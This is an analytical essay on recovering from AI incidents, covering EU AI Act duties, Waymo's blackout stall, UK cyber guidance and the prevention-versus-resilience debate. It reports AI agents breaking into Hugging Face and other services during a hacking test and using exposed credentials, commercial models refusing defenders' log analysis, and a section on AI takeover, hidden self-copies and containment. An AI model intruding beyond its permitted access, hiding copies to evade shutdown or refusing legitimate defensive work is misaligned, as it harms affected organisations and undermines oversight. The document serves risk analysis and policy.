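The EU's AI Act divides resilience by cause. Article 15(4), on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the first paragraph as covering unintentional causes and the second as covering deliberate attacks.

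Oddly, the paragraph on attacks covers recovery in more detail than the paragraph on faults, which mentions only backup and fail-safe plans. The paragraph on attacks calls for measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as data poisoning.

The division creates a legal puzzle, which Nolte and colleagues trace to the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. That act defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidental events. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Suppose a provider's certificate covers recovery from accidental data loss. If "cybersecurity" has the same broad meaning in both laws, the certificate might also count towards the duty on faults. If it has the narrow meaning that Article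 15(5) implies, that part of the certificate has no effect under Article 42(2). The narrow reading seems safer, because Article 42(2) doesn't mention robustness.

The wording also differs, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but "resilient" to attacks. The second sounds stricter, but the practical difference may be small because no system can resist every attack and Article 15(5) requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks.

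It can also be hard to tell which paragraph applies. When a badly formatted document makes an assistant reveal other customers' data, the cause is a fault if the customer sent the document by accident and an attack if they sent it on purpose. The provider sees the same document and failure either way, so preparing one recovery plan for both would be sensible.

The terminology has not settled. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), in its discussion of Article 15, uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to get round its safeguards. The paper treats accidental failures separately, so this usage is intentional, but it differs from the Act, which uses "robustness" for resilience to accidental failures.

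### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of hardware and software products. Under its Article 12 (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, 2024), a high-risk AI product that meets the act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, so manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing twice. The rule takes effect on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman, nine days after the AI Act's first high-risk duties begin.

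Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act does not establish resilience in the sense of Article 15(4) of the AI Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act leaves the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness untouched. The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements include protecting a product's basic functions after an incident, so they are relevant to recovery from attacks. But a manufacturer could meet all of them and still have no way to recover from its own bad model update.

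### Duties to stop

Other parts of the AI Act favour switching a system off. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it "to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

The European Commission's *Article 20* sets a low threshold for action. A provider that has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the problem, and inform the authorities. These duties start on the same dates as Article 15.

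Disabling or recalling a system ends the service for existing deployers, at least for a while. Withdrawal only stops further supply, and a correction may be possible while the system keeps running. Article 20 does not rank these four options or set conditions for a restart. A provider could hardly restart a system it still had reason to think unlawful, so some checking is implicit, but the provider decides what the checks are. The provider must tell deployers what it has done, but the article does not require advance notice, so their service may already be down by then.

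A duty to halt "in a safe state" also assumes that a safe state exists. For an AI agent moving money between two accounts, stopping between the withdrawal and the deposit is not safe, so its stop button would have to finish or reverse the transfer first.

### When stopping is the hazard

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault makes it stop in a safe condition, and fail-operational if it keeps performing its essential function despite the fault. A railway signal that turns red when it breaks is fail-safe, because a stopped train is usually safe. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational, because the plane cannot stop in mid-air. The choice depends on whether stopping is safe, which can change with the surroundings.

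On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopping abruptly at the dark lights, some in the middle of the junction, so that other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage*.

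Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. In a statement on 23 December quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Waymo said these requests had overwhelmed its ability to respond. It told the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. Most crossings seem to have gone well, since Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) gives the company's count of 7,000 dark signals its cars handled successfully. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put more weight on lost contact with remote staff, because the outage had also knocked out mobile networks.

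Much of a fleet can freeze even if cars request checks at only a small share of signals. Suppose 300 cars each reach a dark signal every three minutes and request a check at one signal in ten. That makes 10 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 6, so cars start to pile up. Because waiting cars send no new requests, the queue stops growing when 120 cars are stuck and the other 180 send 6 requests a minute. Each stuck car then waits about 20 minutes.

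Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fail-safe for one robotaxi in ordinary conditions, but it becomes a hazard when hundreds stop for the same reason and depend on the same few people. Axios pointed out that stalled robotaxis could also block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire, when other people most need to get through.

Waymo responded by moving its cars towards fail-operational design. It announced a fleet-wide software update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively", along with changes to its emergency protocols and first-responder training. The drawback is presumably that a car will sometimes cross without a check it would previously have requested. Another option is to make the car fail-operational just long enough to clear the junction and park. Waymo resumed service two days before it announced the update, so its recovery probably depended mainly on the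 city's lights coming back.

### Speed against evidence

Between incidents, the three duties support one another. The logs that help staff detect a fault also help them trace an attacker and find the people affected by a bad decision. Saved versions, drills and a working off switch are useful for all three. During an incident, though, the duties compete for the same machines and limited time.

Recovering quickly can conflict with preserving evidence of what went wrong. A rollback replaces the faulty version, and a restart wipes whatever was in memory. The AI Act partly addresses this problem for serious incidents with high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. The law firm Freshfields notes that the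 provider must also investigate without delay, so it has to decide early whether its investigation would alter the system in this way.

The restriction covers only investigations, so a rollback meant only to stop harm arguably falls outside it. It requires the provider to inform the authorities but not to wait for their permission. A cautious provider could recover and still preserve the evidence by copying the faulty weights, prompts, settings and recent logs to an isolated machine before rolling back.

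A copy may not be enough if the fault depends on the surrounding software or hardware. Saved weights, for example, would not have revealed Anthropic's compiler bug of August 2025. For such faults, an operator that can spare the capacity should take one affected server out of service and leave it running unchanged.

### Containment that breaks a service limit

On 19 November 2026 the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA proposed joint guidance on cyber risk and resilience for financial firms, with comments open until 26 February 2027. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026), the guidance would create no new rules, but the regulators expect firms to review their arrangements and close gaps. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* reported that firms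 are expected to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without using backups that an attacker may have compromised.

A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) explains that attackers' AI agents can try stolen credentials across many systems at once, so firms have to contain attacks much faster than before. But revoking a credential or taking systems offline to do so can push an important service past its impact tolerance, with regulatory consequences.

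Suppose a bank's tolerance for a payments outage is four hours, and an attacker has stolen a credential that 40 of its programs use. Revoking the credential at once stops the attacker, but it also stops payments for six hours while staff give each program a new one. Replacing it one program at a time keeps payments running but takes ten hours, and the attacker can use the old credential until the last program is switched. A manager who looks only at the tolerance will choose the slow method, which could be much worse for customers if the attacker can move their money.

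The bank could reduce the conflict before any attack by setting a limit on exposure as well as on downtime, or by practising the credential replacement until it takes less than four hours.

Under the draft guidance, firms should have clear authority for decisions during an incident, even when information is incomplete, and should assess and document the risks of steps such as taking core systems offline. A&O Shearman advises firms to settle in advance who can authorise containment that may breach a tolerance, how quickly they can decide at night, and when to tell the board. The regulators say they judge managers by the circumstances at the time. A&O Shearman warns that later reviewers will still begin with the knowledge that the outcome was bad, so managers need a record of what they knew and why they acted.

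Firms also have to decide whether to cut off a compromised supplier before an attacker can reach them through it. They usually have to rely on information from the supplier, which is giving every customer the same holding statement. In one case, the PRA found that a senior manager had not taken reasonable steps because the manager had relied on supplier confirmations that were partly statements of intent. A bank that uses an outside AI model would be in the same position if an attacker broke into the developer's systems.

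According to Mondaq's *Operational Resilience*, new reporting rules that apply from 18 March 2027 exempt routine, controlled outages unless they go wrong and breach the reporting thresholds. An emergency shutdown is not routine, so a firm would probably have to report one that cuts off its customers, even if shutting down was the right decision.

### Halting a model that people rely on

When a model misbehaves, the provider's duty to stop it can conflict with the deployer's duty to keep its service going. In the hospital triage example, 18 patients arrive an hour at the busiest times, and the one nurse can see only 10 an hour without the system. Suppose the provider learns that an update has raised the share of patients whose urgency the system rates too low from 5% to 15%. If the provider disables the system immediately, the queue starts growing by 8 patients an hour. If it warns the hospital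 and waits half an hour for a second nurse to arrive, the faulty version rates nine more patients and rates about one more of them too low than it would have before the update.

Half an hour's notice is probably better here, especially as the nurses can ignore the ratings as soon as they hear of the fault. Giving notice would be wrong if the system were missing most heart attacks. Article 20 allows this judgement by letting the provider take whichever action is appropriate, but its word "immediately" will make a nervous provider's lawyers favour switching the system off at once. The provider and hospital could agree on the notice period for each kind of fault when they sign the contract.

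### Recovering from somebody else's AI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face had to recover from an incident involving models it did not run, and at first it did not know whose they were.

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, and one agent had been in Hugging Face's system for about two and a half days before the main activity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to separate real signals from routine noise, eventually detected the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Part of the intrusion took place over a weekend, so the change suggests that weekend cover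 had been a weakness.

OpenAI's role in detection is less clear than Hugging Face's. OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already started containing it when the two teams made contact. According to Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the containment. OpenAI's statement does not say when the team discovered the activity, so the accounts may be compatible.

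Notification happened in stages. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in, said it had informed the police, and recommended that users replace their access tokens. OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later. By 28 July it had also found that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few accounts in other tests. It was contacting the owners of the services, some of whom may not have known there was an incident they needed to recover from.

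To restore its systems, Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced credentials. It also checked that its published software was clean and found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes access, modification and publication. The agents had gained permission to change some of the source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had shipped. The check on published files is the most important one for a platform that others download from, because a tampered model could have spread the incident to thousands of users.

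Other companies' safety measures slowed the recovery. Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house before an incident, which also keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials from leaving the company. It does not conclude that hosted models should drop their filters.

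Only OpenAI could deal with the source. It deactivated the unreleased prototype involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which stopped the model without destroying the evidence. It also tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed research, and brought in outside reviewers. Its technical report includes a plan to centralise and strengthen its incident response.

Legal responsibility was less obvious. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew the source of the breach, and according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent may matter to prosecutors, but Hugging Face had to rebuild the same machines either way.

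The definitions and duties of resilience fit this case badly. OpenAI's models never stopped working, so under TR 24028 they had nothing to recover from. Article 20 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems on the market or in service, which would normally exclude an internal research prototype. The victim mainly needed to learn quickly whose agents these were and what they had done. A useful duty would therefore require companies that test powerful agents to keep searchable records of the agents' outside connections and answer promptly when another organisation reports an attack.

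### What to do first

Several orders of priority are in use or on offer:

| Order | Example | Works best for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore service, then repair the cause | OpenAI's outage of 25 July 2026 | Outages, when a trusted earlier version exists | The fault returns, as it did that night |
| Contain, verify, then restore | Sangfor's tests before a new filter goes live | Wrong answers and suspected attacks | A long wait without a fallback |
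| Contain, restore a minimum service, then rebuild | The UK National Cyber Security Centre's July 2026 guidance | Attacks that disable much of an organisation | Temporary workarounds that nobody checks |
| Preserve evidence, inform the authorities, then investigate changes | Article 73 of the AI Act | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Harm continues if the system is still running |

The National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) guidance is for organisations that have suffered a highly disruptive cyberattack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*, organisations should spend the first hours and days on defensive action, setting up leadership and controlling communications. They should then work towards "minimum viable operations", perhaps with workarounds, and only later fix the causes and rebuild. Professional Security's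 *NCSC guidance on recovery* quotes the NCSC's advice that recovery should proceed "in a controlled way".

The orderings mostly put containment early but differ on whether to restore service before verifying the fix. For an outage, restoring first is reasonable, because a failed attempt usually only prolongs the downtime. For a model that gives wrong answers, an unverified restart can bring back the harm that the operator has just stopped. A sensible default is therefore to contain the fault, copy the evidence, verify the replacement and restore service in stages. If people's safety depends on the service, the operator should start the fallback before checking anything. In Waymo's case, the most urgent task was getting the cars out of the junctions.

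### Who may restart the system

The power to stop an AI system and the power to restart it should usually belong to different people. Any trained person on duty should be able to stop it, since a mistaken stop normally causes only some downtime. Restarting should require test results and the agreement of someone whose performance is not judged by the service's uptime, because a mistaken restart can harm thousands of people before anyone notices. Where stopping is dangerous, as with robotaxis, the person on duty should also be able to switch the system to a reduced mode.

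A model's provider and deployer each have only part of the information needed to decide when to restart it. In the triage example, the provider can show that the restored version passes its 300 test cases, but only the hospital knows whether enough nurses are on shift to watch it closely. The provider should therefore vouch for the model, and the hospital should decide when to switch it on. If the provider could restart the system remotely on its own, the hospital could not be sure of keeping it off.

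Requiring two people slows recovery at night, and a small firm may have only one engineer. The operator can approve routine cases in advance. For example, the engineer on duty could restore any version that had passed its full tests in the past month, provided the cause of the incident was known and there was no sign of an attack. Anything else would wait for the second person while the fallback ran.

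Providers could also be required to get an outside authority's approval before restarting a system. This would remove the provider's commercial interest in declaring its own system fixed, but the authority would need test facilities and staff on call, and its delays would affect people who needed the service. Requiring approval seems justified after a death but excessive after most other incidents. The AI Act does not generally require it when a provider has stopped its own system. Hugging Face had no formal say in whether OpenAI's prototype would ever run again, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review.

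A&O Shearman warns that AI tools can make mistakes even as they speed up an incident investigation, and that early accounts tend to become the official record. Whoever authorises a restart should therefore check the cause against the original logs, not just an AI-written summary. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to practise both shutting down and restarting, so staff drills should include the decision to restart.

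## Whether recovery can stand in for prevention

The rules on who may restart an AI system assume that it has an acceptable state to return to. Usually it does, and some writers conclude that society should rely more on recovering from AI incidents and less on preventing them. Their argument has four premises:

- Nobody can foresee every AI incident, so some will happen however hard people try to prevent them.
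- People can repair most of the harm afterwards.
- Organisations and governments can build the capacity to recover in advance, without knowing what will go wrong.
- Building this capacity restricts the development of AI less than prevention does, because prevention often means delaying or forbidding something that would have been harmless.

### Where the argument comes from

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He opposed requiring proof that a new technology is safe before anyone tries it, because people discover many dangers only by trying things. Money spent guarding against dangers that never arrive also can't be spent on the one that does, whereas wealth,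 knowledge and spare capacity help in almost any emergency.

Wildavsky thought prevention made sense when people understand a danger well and the remedy is fairly safe, but he preferred resilience when the danger is speculative and the remedy could itself do harm. His case for trial and error depended on keeping the trials small, so that people could survive their errors and learn from them.

Resilience engineering, which Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and other safety researchers developed in the 2000s, grew partly out of studies of accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine. Its main idea is that complex systems stay safe because people keep adjusting to conditions that the designers did not expect. Hollnagel lists four abilities that a resilient organisation needs: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. He therefore treats anticipation as part of resilience, and the field gives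 little support for replacing prevention with recovery.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known version of this argument for AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, however capable it is. They recommend "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, will make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

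Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "resilience" to mean more than recovery. The term covers anything done now that improves society's ability to deal with unexpected developments later, including better defences. In a guide to their essay, AI as Normal Technology, on their website, they add that policymakers will have to react quickly to effects nobody can foresee, and they criticise "the false comfort of prediction". They also concede that they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones.

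### The dispute over speed

Most replies to Narayanan and Kapoor question how much time society will have. Scott Alexander, a writer who works with the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, replied in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The blogger oliviahelens writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

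In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that very capable AI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it in the near future. So they disagree more about whether AI will spread slowly than about whether resilience would be enough if it did.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay of the same name, Narayanan says society has "work to do" on catastrophic risks but is on track. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* responds to a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects so far look normal but thinks its emerging capabilities justify restricting what companies can release. It describes the drawbacks of such restrictions and proposes ways to improve resilience without them. It also discusses why governments have been reluctant to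 invest in resilience. That reluctance is a difficulty for its argument, because capacity that governments could build but don't is no substitute for prevention.

### How many incidents are unforeseeable?

Critics can fairly answer the first premise by arguing that many incidents are foreseeable. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It attributes these incidents to weak incentives and accountability as well as gaps in the science.

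Several incidents in the earlier sections support the case for prevention. OpenAI's testers had noticed something off about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a delay on deletions would have saved PocketOS's database. Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug was harder to foresee, because a workaround for one fault had been hiding another.

Defenders of resilience can rightly say that failures look obvious only afterwards, and that no company has enough staff to guard against everything that could go wrong. Every operator therefore needs a way to recover, but this is no reason to stop preventing the failures that people do understand.

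### Harm that nobody can repair

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the main objection to the second premise in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that trial and error cannot work for such risks because nobody would be left in a position to learn from the error.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can estimate the probability of such outcomes well enough to justify severe restrictions, and that restrictions do lasting harm too. This is a reasonable objection to any particular restriction that rests on a guess. But it does not make the second premise true of catastrophes, and uncertainty about a risk is not evidence that the risk is small.

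People can sometimes learn from a smaller version of a failure without first suffering a catastrophe. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within about a month that their models had broken into other companies' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. This kind of learning only works if the small failure comes first and people change their behaviour before the large one.

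Most irreversible harms, such as a death or a leaked medical record, are much smaller than extinction. Society could handle them much as a careful operator handles an AI agent, by letting people experiment freely where mistakes can be repaired and requiring evidence of safety beforehand where they can't.

### Failures that spread faster than people respond

The ability to recover from an incident helps only if recovery starts in time. Suppose a fault spreads between AI agents, starting with one, and the number of faulty agents doubles every ten minutes. If staff contain it after 20 minutes, they have four agents to repair, but if they take two hours, they have 4,096. Taking six times as long leaves them with about a thousand times as many agents to repair.

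One answer is to automate the first part of the response. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that operators install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock markets already halt trading after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave a safe range. In AI, a circuit breaker might limit how many decisions a system can make in a minute, or disconnect a group of agents whose activity suddenly rises.

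Circuit breakers work well for failures with a recognisable signature, such as a surge in activity, but less well for silent degradation, which may not trip them. They can also do harm by tripping when nothing is wrong. Gruetzemacher wants a broken breaker to default to disconnection, which suits a trading system but could be dangerous for a fleet of robotaxis, as the San Francisco power cut showed. He acknowledges the problem of false alarms and thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power grids and other critical infrastructure.

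### Firms that stop preventing because they can recover

The fourth premise counts the lighter burden on developers as a benefit, but some of that burden may move to other people. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they no longer bear all the consequences.

Suppose a company can spend £300,000 a year on testing that cuts its yearly chance of a serious incident from 20% to 5%. An incident costs the company £4 million in lost business and its customers £3 million. The testing prevents an average of £600,000 a year in losses to the company, so it is worth paying for. The company then builds a fast rollback system, which cuts its own loss from an incident to £1 million. Its customers still lose £3 million, because the harm happens before anyone notices the fault.

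| | Testing, no fast rollback | Fast rollback, no testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company's average yearly cost, including testing | £500,000 | £200,000 |
| Customers' average yearly loss | £150,000 | £600,000 |
| Total | £650,000 | £800,000 |

With the rollback in place, testing saves the company only £150,000 a year, so a company that looks only at its own costs will stop testing. The company is then better off, even after paying a moderate amount for the rollback, but society as a whole is worse off.

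Liability is the usual remedy. If the company had to compensate its customers in full, testing would again save it £600,000 a year, and it would keep both testing and rollback. But customers can claim only if they know that a fault harmed them and can prove it, which is hard when a system has given slightly worse answers for a month. Many victims would also have no contract with the company.

The same worry applies to whole societies. If governments and charities get better at stopping engineered pandemics, AI developers might put less effort into preventing their models from giving dangerous biological advice. The effect is probably small as long as developers face lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputations. It could grow if developers cited society's pandemic defences to justify weaker safeguards and regulators accepted the argument.

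The logs and tests that a company needs for recovery also help it prevent incidents. It isn't clear whether recovery work in AI companies does more to strengthen prevention or to weaken it, and no study seems to have measured this.

### Resilience as a complement

Most researchers who work on society's resilience to AI want it alongside prevention. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them gets harder as more developers become able to build them. They therefore propose reducing the harm a given capability causes once it has spread, through measures that help people avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. For a fraud that uses cloned voices, a law against impersonation might deter criminals, a call-back rule at the bank would stop the payment, and a refund would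 repair the loss.

In voice-cloning fraud, only the refund is recovery. The call-back rule prevents harm, although it does so after criminals already have the model. Much of the argument over prevention and resilience is about where to intervene in the chain of events that leads to harm, and many measures that people call resilience are a late form of prevention.

Bengio and colleagues moved in the same direction between 2025 and 2026. The first Singapore Consensus had three areas of research: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth, because growing numbers of incidents show that preventing harm is not enough by itself. Its priorities for incident response and resilience include:

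- tools that help defenders to patch software faster, including in critical infrastructure
- shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI
- worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, to make weapons harder to build
- clear procedures inside organisations for escalating concerns

The first three areas remain, so the recovery requirement adds to prevention. Security professionals have long taken a similar position. Chris Hosking of the security firm SentinelOne told ITPro that organisations need to build strong defences and prepare for a breach.

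### Recovering after losing control of an AI

Gruetzemacher applies these ideas to the most extreme incidents, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He distinguishes three kinds of work that people often treat as one.

Response deals with the incident itself and has two steps. Containment cuts the system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Threat neutralisation then removes the system before anyone lifts the containment, because otherwise the danger would return. Recovery repairs the damage, including the damage from containment. Resilience is advance preparation that makes response and recovery easier. This definition is narrower than the usual one and excludes recovery.

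He distinguishes accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI works against its operators. Circuit breakers suit accidents. An adversary calls for escalation, in which authorities impose stronger measures step by step and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures into three classes:

| Class | Typical measures | Recovery |
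|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating a system, or shutting down at most one data centre | Fairly straightforward, though the damage can still be serious |
| 1 | Disconnecting networks or closing regions of cloud computing | Likely to include economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production over a wide area | Could affect food, water and medical care for billions of people |

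For classes 1 and 2, containment is itself a disaster from which society has to recover. Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities should use a class only when the AI's harm roughly matches the harm the class would cause. This principle is sensible, but authorities would have to compare two very uncertain estimates quickly.

It is hard to know when recovery from an adversarial system can safely begin, because the system might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, ready to restart when the network returns. Gruetzemacher thinks the only sure way to prevent this is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely or replace the equipment. He also thinks officials should judge a recovery by more than its speed. A recovery that restored power but left a few people in control of everything, or removed society's ability to change course later, would be inadequate.

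He recommends two kinds of resilience. One prepares society for containment, for example with plans for feeding people during a long power cut, so that leaders are more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. The other aims to ensure that people can always regain control. For example, robots might need regular authorisation from hardware that people control, and power stations might keep a physical shutdown that hackers could not override. This second kind is prevention, since it only works if it is in place before the incident.

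The framework is preliminary. It leaves out how people would detect and verify a loss of control, although every later step depends on both. Gruetzemacher also argues that strong resilience would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because it could not be confident of success. That assumes the AI would weigh its chances cautiously, and there is little basis yet for knowing whether it would.

### A benefits system that stops the wrong payments

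Suppose a government office uses AI to score benefit claims for signs of fraud, and suspends payments on claims with high scores. After a faulty update, it wrongly suspends payments to 400 more people each month, who are owed £800 a month on average. The office discovers the fault after three months, when it has wrongly stopped paying 1,200 people and owes them about £1.9 million.

The argument for resilience works fairly well here. The office can restore the previous version in a day, find the 1,200 people in its records, pay them what it owes with interest and withdraw the accusations. It can prepare for this without predicting the exact fault, by keeping old versions and a record of which version scored each claim. Banning such systems would also lose whatever good they do.

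The office cannot repair all the harm by paying the arrears, though. A family that could not pay its rent for three months may have lost its home. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how severe such harm can be. From 2015 the government used an automated calculation, much simpler than AI, to demand repayment of benefits from hundreds of thousands of people who often owed nothing. In 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million. The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

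Robodebt also kept running for years after people began to complain, so recovery was possible for a long time before the government attempted it.

A small amount of prevention would make most of the remaining harm repairable. The office could keep paying people whose claims are flagged until a member of staff has checked them. If the system flags 1,000 claims a month and each check takes half an hour, that is 500 hours of work, or between three and four full-time staff. A claimant with a wrong score would then receive a worrying letter but would not lose the rent money.

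### A model whose weights have been stolen

Suppose thieves copy the weights of one of the most advanced models. The developer can find out how they got in, replace its credentials and secure its servers, but the thieves can still run, alter and pass on their copy.

| Premise | Faulty benefits system | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could foresee it | Partly true of the particular fault | Mostly false, since theft of weights is a familiar risk |
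| People can repair the harm | Mostly true, if the office acts quickly | False of the theft itself, and of the worst uses of the model |
| People can build recovery capacity in advance | True | True of defences against misuse, but not of getting the copy back |
| Relying on recovery restricts development less | True, though claimants bear part of the cost | True at first, but the public bears the risk |

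The premise about repair fails decisively. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about models whose developers publish the weights, since the risks then spread across borders irreversibly and the safeguards are fairly easy to remove. Stealing the weights has the same result if the thieves publish them, and a worse one in some respects if they keep them secret, because defenders may not know what they are facing.

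Supporters of resilience have a partial answer. Having a model doesn't guarantee being able to do harm with it, and good defences elsewhere could stop many attacks. Thieves gain much less if software companies have already fixed the weaknesses the model could find and DNA suppliers refuse suspicious orders. The thieves' advantage may also last less than a year, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones.

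The thieves could still do a great deal of damage in that year, and the fading advantage is little comfort if it fades because everyone has a similar model. The defences also have to be in place before the thieves start, and they work by preventing attacks. Recovery in the ordinary sense can compensate the victims of a fraud or rebuild a hacked network, but it cannot bring back people killed with a biological weapon. The company therefore has a strong reason to spend heavily on protecting the weights, and if it cannot protect them, the case for delaying the model is much stronger than it was for the benefits system.

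### Does spending on resilience work?

The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's resilience programme and sets out its aims in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought making AI safe mainly meant aligning models with human intentions, and that it now sees this as only part of the problem. The programme begins with four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for organisations with few resources, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people.

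He compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safe through building codes, insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing. Most of those measures prevent or limit accidents, and few help anyone recover. He points out that society took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but has only years to do so with AI. The comparison therefore supports building defences, but it offers less reassurance that society will build them in time.

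ITPro reported that the Foundation had committed $25 billion to resilience, but that figure also covers life sciences and curing disease. Zaremba said the resilience grants then nearing completion totalled more than $130 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the Foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024. According to a December 2026 report on a tax filing by OpenAI, it gave about $41 million in 2025, and over the past eight months it has approved $1 billion across all its programmes and paid out several hundred million.

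SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new diseases in wastewater and nasal swabs, has the clearest target. It reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it doesn't need to know in advance which germ to look for. The Foundation gave it $17.2 million to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from 14 days to 3 within a year. If infections double every three days, a warning 11 days earlier arrives when there are about a thirteenth as many infections. The earlier warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and SecureBio says that a system that could protect a whole country would need much more money.

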